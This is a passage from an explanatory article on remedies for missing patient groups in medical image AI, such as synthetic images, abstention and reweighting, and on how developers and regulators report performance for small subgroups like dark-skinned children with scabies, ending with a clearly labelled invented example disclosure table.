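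FairGen's physicians can supply some of the missing information. A doctor who has treated psoriasis on dark skin knows something that the dataset may not contain, and passes on a little of that knowledge with each choice between two pictures. But if both pictures show pink psoriasis, neither choice will correct the colour. Doctors can also misjudge photographs of dark skin, as the three dermatologists did with DDI.

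Li and colleagues also asked an expert to compare real and generated images without knowing which was which. In 17 of 20 comparisons of skin images, the expert thought the generated one showed the disease better. This suggests that the disease is recognisable in the generated images, though with 20 comparisons the true rate of preference could be from about 64% to 95%. The test doesn't show that the generated images vary as much as real patients do. If a generator produced only textbook cases, the expert might still prefer its images in most comparisons, but a classifier trained on them could do poorly on mild or unusual cases.

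Another piece of their evidence is ambiguous. They plotted the embeddings of the generated images and found different skin tones thoroughly mixed, which they take as a sign of fairness. But the plot could look the same if the generator drew the disease identically on every skin tone.

Doctors were less involved in checking the Bologna images. They helped select the real pictures, but computer scientists judged the generated ones, and the team was still building a tool for dermatologists to review them.

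These problems are less serious when a collection has many real images from the group and lacks only variety in lighting, angle or background, because the generator can learn from those images how the disease looks. Training is also fairly quick, as each of FairGen's generators took between 19 and 33 hours.

### Models that decline to answer

A developer who cannot fill a gap can stop the model from answering for patients in that group, which is called abstention. In the simplest version, a health worker enters the patient's age and skin type, and the software declines to answer if the training data had fewer than, say, 30 patients with that combination. The uncovered patterns found in an audit could serve as the list of patient groups to refer elsewhere.

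In another version, the software compares the picture's embedding with those of the training images and declines to answer if even the nearest ones are too far away. This could catch a phone photo sent to a model trained only on dermoscopic close-ups. Like SkinMap's density measure, it would miss a dark-skinned child whose embedding lies among those of adults. A third version declines when the model's confidence is low, but a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, especially when the disease is not on its list.

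Google's photo software labelled a dark-skinned woman a gorilla, and the company responded by blocking that label. This prevented a repeat of the insult but did not make the software better at recognising dark-skinned people. Asudeh and colleagues, who describe the case, argue that the better remedy is enough training data for each group.

Abstention can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model is tested on 100 dark-skinned children, abstains on 80 and is right for 18 of the other 20. Its accuracy on the cases it diagnosed is 90%, but only 18 of the 100 children got a correct diagnosis. Developers therefore need to report both accuracy and the abstention rate for each group.

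Whether a model can safely decline to answer depends on who else can see the child. In Bologna, that could be a paediatric dermatologist. In rural Malawi, there may be no one, and the children for whom the model declines could be the ones it was supposed to help. Even there, a wrong answer could be worse than none if it led the health worker to treat scabies with a steroid cream.

### Choosing between the approaches

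| Approach | What it needs | What it can fix | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | Patients, consent and reliable diagnoses | Absent and rare groups, in both training and testing | Slow, and the images may all come from one clinic |
| Reweighting or separate models | Group labels and a varied set of images | A compromise that favours the larger group | The model memorises a few patients |
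| Separate cut-offs | Group labels and some images for setting the cut-off | Scores that run too high or too low for one group | Useless if the scores cannot separate sick from healthy |
| Synthetic images | Real examples of the disease in that group, and doctors to check the results | Too little variety in lighting, angle or background | Convincing pictures of the wrong symptoms |
| Declining to answer | A way to recognise unfamiliar patients, and someone to refer them to | Some wrong diagnoses | Patients go without an answer |

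When a group has only three images, only new photographs could both train the model on that group and test it. It may not take many, since about 125 images of dark skin, along with others from the same clinics, were enough to close the performance gap on DDI. Reweighting and synthetic images become more useful once a collection has a few dozen varied patients from the group.

Developers would then have to decide how to divide the new patients between training and testing. If they photographed 100 dark-skinned children with scabies and used all of them for training, they would have none left to test the model on. Keeping all 100 for testing would not improve the model, but it would let them estimate its sensitivity. If the model recognised scabies in 85 of the children, its sensitivity in this group would probably be between 77% and 91%.

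Cross-validation lets developers use every child for both training and testing. They split the children into five groups of 20, train a model on four groups and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until every child has been in a test once. If they use an image generator, they must retrain it each time without the test children, because its images could otherwise carry details of those children into the training data.

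## What must developers disclose about small patient groups?

As of December 2026, no US or EU rule in force clearly requires a developer to report how well a model works on a combination such as dark-skinned children with scabies. Few developers publish results even for one attribute at a time.

### How many publish results by group?

Very few skin-cancer studies report accuracy by skin type. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues, 2026) combined the findings of 37 earlier reviews. One found that only 1 of 114 studies gave results for all skin types, a strict test that a study comparing only light with dark skin would fail. Another found 22 studies with at least 10% skin of colour in their training data, but none of them gave results by Fitzpatrick type. Those teams had already found diverse images, so they could probably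 have reported at least a rough comparison.

Commercial radiology products have a slightly better record. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examined 545 published tests of 252 products.

| Attribute | Studies with results by group | Studies that also gave each group's size |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 67 | 40 |
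| Race or ethnicity | 9 | 8 |
| Any of the three | 83 | 77 |

The 77 studies cover 52 products, which leaves about 200 without a published test of this kind. Neither newer studies nor studies funded by the manufacturer were significantly more likely to include results by group.

Group sizes matter because a product can perform well on average but very poorly in a small group. Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product, had an average sensitivity of 84% across 27 studies. Women made up 47% of patients on average, so by Walston and colleagues' calculation the product's sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, as Asian patients did in a typical dataset, it could be zero. These limits strictly depend on each group's share of the sick patients, rather than of all patients, so developers would need to publish that share too.

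The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for most medical devices it authorises. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 691 AI devices and found results by patient group in 60 of them (8.7%). Of these, 49 gave results by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity and one by skin tone. The share giving results by group rose from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of those cleared since.

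A more recent figure of 25% overstates how often summaries include results on fairness. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) found evidence about fairness in 130 of 519 summaries from 2021 to 2025. But they had already excluded 586 of the original 1,105 summaries because these contained nothing relevant to trustworthy AI, so the share of all summaries is about 12%. They also counted descriptions of how a company had tried to reduce bias, even if they included no results.

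Japan seems to be further behind on disclosure. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product approved there with results broken down by age, sex or ethnicity.

All these reviews counted one attribute at a time. Results for combinations must be even rarer, since a study that reported on dark-skinned children would normally count as reporting on both age and skin type.

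When a result is missing from the public summary, the company may still have run the test and left the result out, as Salih and colleagues point out. A doctor deciding whether to use the device on a child has no way to tell whether it did.

### How many devices were tested on children?

In a Microsoft Research post, *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Lu, Hua and Erdman cite 22 of 692 devices, or 3.2%. Other writers cite 17%, but that figure measures something different.

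The 17% comes from *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024). It is the share of devices labelled for people under 18 (149 of 876), whether or not they were tested on children. The 22 devices were both approved for children and openly evaluated on them. The paper's close equivalent to that group is 28 of 876 devices, also 3.2%. Of the other 121 devices labelled for children, 22 had been tested only on adults and 99 had summaries that didn't make clear whether the test included children.

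Studies also differ in how many devices they count as labeled for children. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) found that 69 of 692 devices were approved for children in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found 42 of 952 in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*.

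| Devices | Share | What the researchers counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 of 876 | 17.0% | Label covers people under 18 | Brewster and colleagues |
| 69 of 692 | 10.0% | Approved for children | Muralidharan and colleagues |
| 42 of 952 | 4.4% | Label gives specific ages under 18 | Zapotoczny and colleagues |
| 28 of 876 | 3.2% | Label covers people under 18, and the reported test included some | Brewster and colleagues |
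| 22 of 692 | 3.2% | Approved for children and openly evaluated on them | Lu and colleagues |

New approvals cannot explain the jump from 69 to 149. The longer list has 184 more devices, and 80 of them (43%) would have to be for children, but Muralidharan and colleagues found that the share never exceeded 20% in any year. Vague labels are the more likely reason. Zapotoczny and colleagues put 102 devices in a separate category because their labels read "all ages" or mentioned adults and children only in general terms. Adding these to the 42 gives 144 devices (15%), close to Brewster and colleagues' figure.

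The legal definition of "paediatric" adds to the confusion. US device law counts patients as paediatric up to the age of 21, according to the FDA, so a company could test a device on 20-year-olds and correctly call the test paediatric. Most of these researchers stopped at 17. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 devices whose labels included specific ages under 22, but 74 of those were only for people aged 18 or over.

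Of the 948 devices with a usable label, 565 had no patient age on it. A hospital might well use one of these devices on a child. The adult-trained heart models described earlier show the risk, because Lu and colleagues reported that they were wrong for up to half of the healthy children aged 0 to 1.

### What the rules ask for

By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market because the company showed they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Companies must validate their software, but Brewster and colleagues note that they don't have to say whether the test included children. The labelling rules for devices, unlike those for drugs, also contain no instructions about age.

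The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices includes recommendations for showing that a company has addressed the risk of bias, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for Development of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The draft recommends reporting performance for relevant groups of patients and gives examples such as sex, age and race. A company could report results for combinations of these attributes, but reporting each one separately would also follow the examples. FDA guidance is also nonbinding, and the Congressional Research Service describes the agency's recent approach as "somewhat deregulatory" in certain cases.

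The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside review before sale. Article 10 requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system is meant for. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and look for biases that could affect people's health. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include, when appropriate, the system's performance for "specific persons or groups of persons".

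The Act doesn't define a group by the number of attributes, so dark-skinned children could count as a group, just as children could. But it doesn't tell developers to check combinations, and the phrase "when appropriate" could allow them to report only on broad groups. Even a representative dataset can contain too few people from a rare group to test performance in that group.

These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2, 2028. For now, a device needs a CE mark. According to Walston and colleagues, the mark indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, not that it is safe for any particular group of patients, and companies don't have to publish the evidence in a peer-reviewed journal. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025)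 point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that Europe has no counterpart to the FDA's public list of AI devices. Without such a list, outsiders would struggle even to count how many companies report results by group.

The STANDING Together recommendations on health datasets, published in December 2024, are voluntary and were agreed on by an international group of researchers, clinicians and patients. Under them, people who publish a dataset should describe which groups it includes, which are missing and how they recorded each attribute. Developers who use the dataset should decide in advance which groups are at risk of harm in the setting where the model will be used, and report the model's performance for each group.

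The recommendations come closest to covering combinations, because the groups depend on the setting rather than on a list of attributes. A team building a scabies model for Malawi, for example, would have good reason to name young children with dark skin. But developers choose which groups to name, and the recommendations are voluntary.

### Privacy and small groups

Privacy law restricts some of the information a developer needs to test a model on dark-skinned children with scabies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids using data about health or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research. A diagnosis is health data. Skin type isn't a listed category, but it probably counts as health data when it is in a medical record, and it can suggest ethnic origin.

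People who publish datasets often leave out patient attributes. Lu and colleagues suggest that some omit ages because they fear that someone could use them to identify a patient. Ages can also be lost when images are reused. Of 16 public datasets that reused images from other collections, eight drew on sources that had recorded ages, and all eight left the ages out.

The AI Act, as passed, makes an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use protected data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the protected data, replace names with codes, and record why they needed it. They must not share the data with other organisations, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends.

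A developer could argue strongly that synthetic data would be inadequate for a missing combination, because synthetic skin images did poorly at identifying the groups a classifier served worst. The other conditions cause more difficulty, since an outside auditor can't easily repeat a test on data the developer isn't allowed to share, and a developer who deletes the data may have to collect it again for the next version. The exception also permits this use of the data without requiring anyone to record skin type.

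Publishing a table of results is much less risky than publishing patient records, but very small cells can still identify someone. If a clinic reported that it had tested one dark-skinned two-year-old with a rare disease, neighbours might recognise the child. The usual solution is to replace small counts with "fewer than 10". The totals also need care, because readers can use them to calculate a hidden count. If a table gives a total of 130 children and the visible cells add up to 126, the hidden cell must contain four.

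Hiding counts of one to nine patients does little harm, because results from so few patients are almost uninformative. Developers should still publish counts of zero, because doctors need to know them and they describe no patient.

### Who should choose the combinations?

Nobody can test every combination, so someone has to choose.

A regulator could set a fixed list of patient groups for developers to report on, such as three age bands crossed with two skin-type groups. Hospitals could then compare products directly, and reviewers could pool results from several small tests. A company also couldn't leave out the groups for which its model does badly.

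Even a fixed list of groups depends on how each group is defined. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a study of 60 papers from a leading fairness conference, which found 14 different ways of dividing people by race. None matched the US census categories. Small changes in definition can double the measured gap between groups. A list written in one country may also leave out divisions that matter in another, such as caste in South Asia or town and countryside in Africa.

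Developers can instead identify groups at risk by starting from the disease and the place where the tool is used. Mahamadou and colleagues tried this at Stanford's hospital system by interviewing patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools. One flags unnecessary laboratory tests, one looks for a rare heart condition and one predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. They identified 11 groups at risk, most of them defined by social circumstances or medical facts. A standard demographic list would have missed many of these groups.

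Developers could ask health workers which patient groups to report on. For scabies, a dermatologist would probably separate toddlers from teenagers, because the rash appears in different places. A health worker in Malawi might also separate cases by the kind of phone used. This approach finds groups that matter, but the result depends on whom the developer asks, and a company could choose people who are unlikely to raise difficult questions. Two companies would also end up with different groups, so a hospital couldn't compare their products.

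Software can suggest attributes too. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed to check a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. In a set of medical images, the attributes most likely to cause bias were the images' height, width and year of collection. In a set of health records, the doctor's specialty posed a greater risk of bias than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. Few people would have listed these attributes. But such a tool can only assess recorded attributes, and it cannot show how a disease looks in patients who aren't in the data.

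The best arrangement is probably a short compulsory list of patient groups, plus others that the developer chooses to suit the disease and setting. The developer should publish the extra groups, and the reasons for choosing them, before testing starts. Otherwise it could test first and then report only the groups with good results.

A duty to disclose costs companies much less than a duty to test, because a company that hasn't tested a group can write "untested". Companies may object to the cost of testing. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that the FDA took a median of 162 days to review devices labelled for specific ages under 18, compared with 134 for others, and they warn that demands for more evidence could discourage investment in devices for children. Compulsory testing might also lead companies to exclude children from the label.

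### An example of a useful disclosure

The next table shows an invented disclosure for a model built to detect scabies in phone photographs. The counts are of patients, not images. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Age | Skin type | Scabies patients in training | Scabies found | False alarms in patients without scabies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and over | I–IV | 800 | 180 of 200: 90% (85–93%) | 40 of 400: 10% (7–13%) |
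| 18 and over | V–VI | 240 | 51 of 60: 85% (74–92%) | 15 of 100: 15% (9–23%) |
| 5 to 17 | I–IV | 320 | 68 of 80: 85% (76–91%) | 18 of 150: 12% (8–18%) |
| 5 to 17 | V–VI | 120 | 21 of 30: 70% (52–83%) | 12 of 60: 20% (12–32%) |
| Under 5 | I–IV | 80 | 18 of 20: 90% (70–97%) | 5 of 50: 10% (4–21%) |
| Under 5 | V–VI | Fewer than 10 | **Untested** | **Untested** |

A conventional report on the same test would give an overall sensitivity of 87%. If it broke the results down by one attribute at a time, it would give 80% for skin types V and VI and 90% for children under five. The figure for children under five would be misleading, because none of those children had type V or VI skin.

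The 70% figure for older children with dark skin suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, because the true figure could be 83%, about as good as for the other groups. A hospital that saw this row would know it needed a larger test.

To help users interpret the numbers, the developer should state whether a doctor judged skin type in person or from a photograph, which countries and clinics the patients came from, and whether anyone checked for duplicates between the training and test images. If the model can decline to answer, the table also needs a column showing each group's abstention rate.

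The two-year-old in Malawi belongs in the last row. A clinic that mostly treats such children would learn from that row that the 87% doesn't measure how well the model works for its patients, and that it should test the model on some of them before relying on it.
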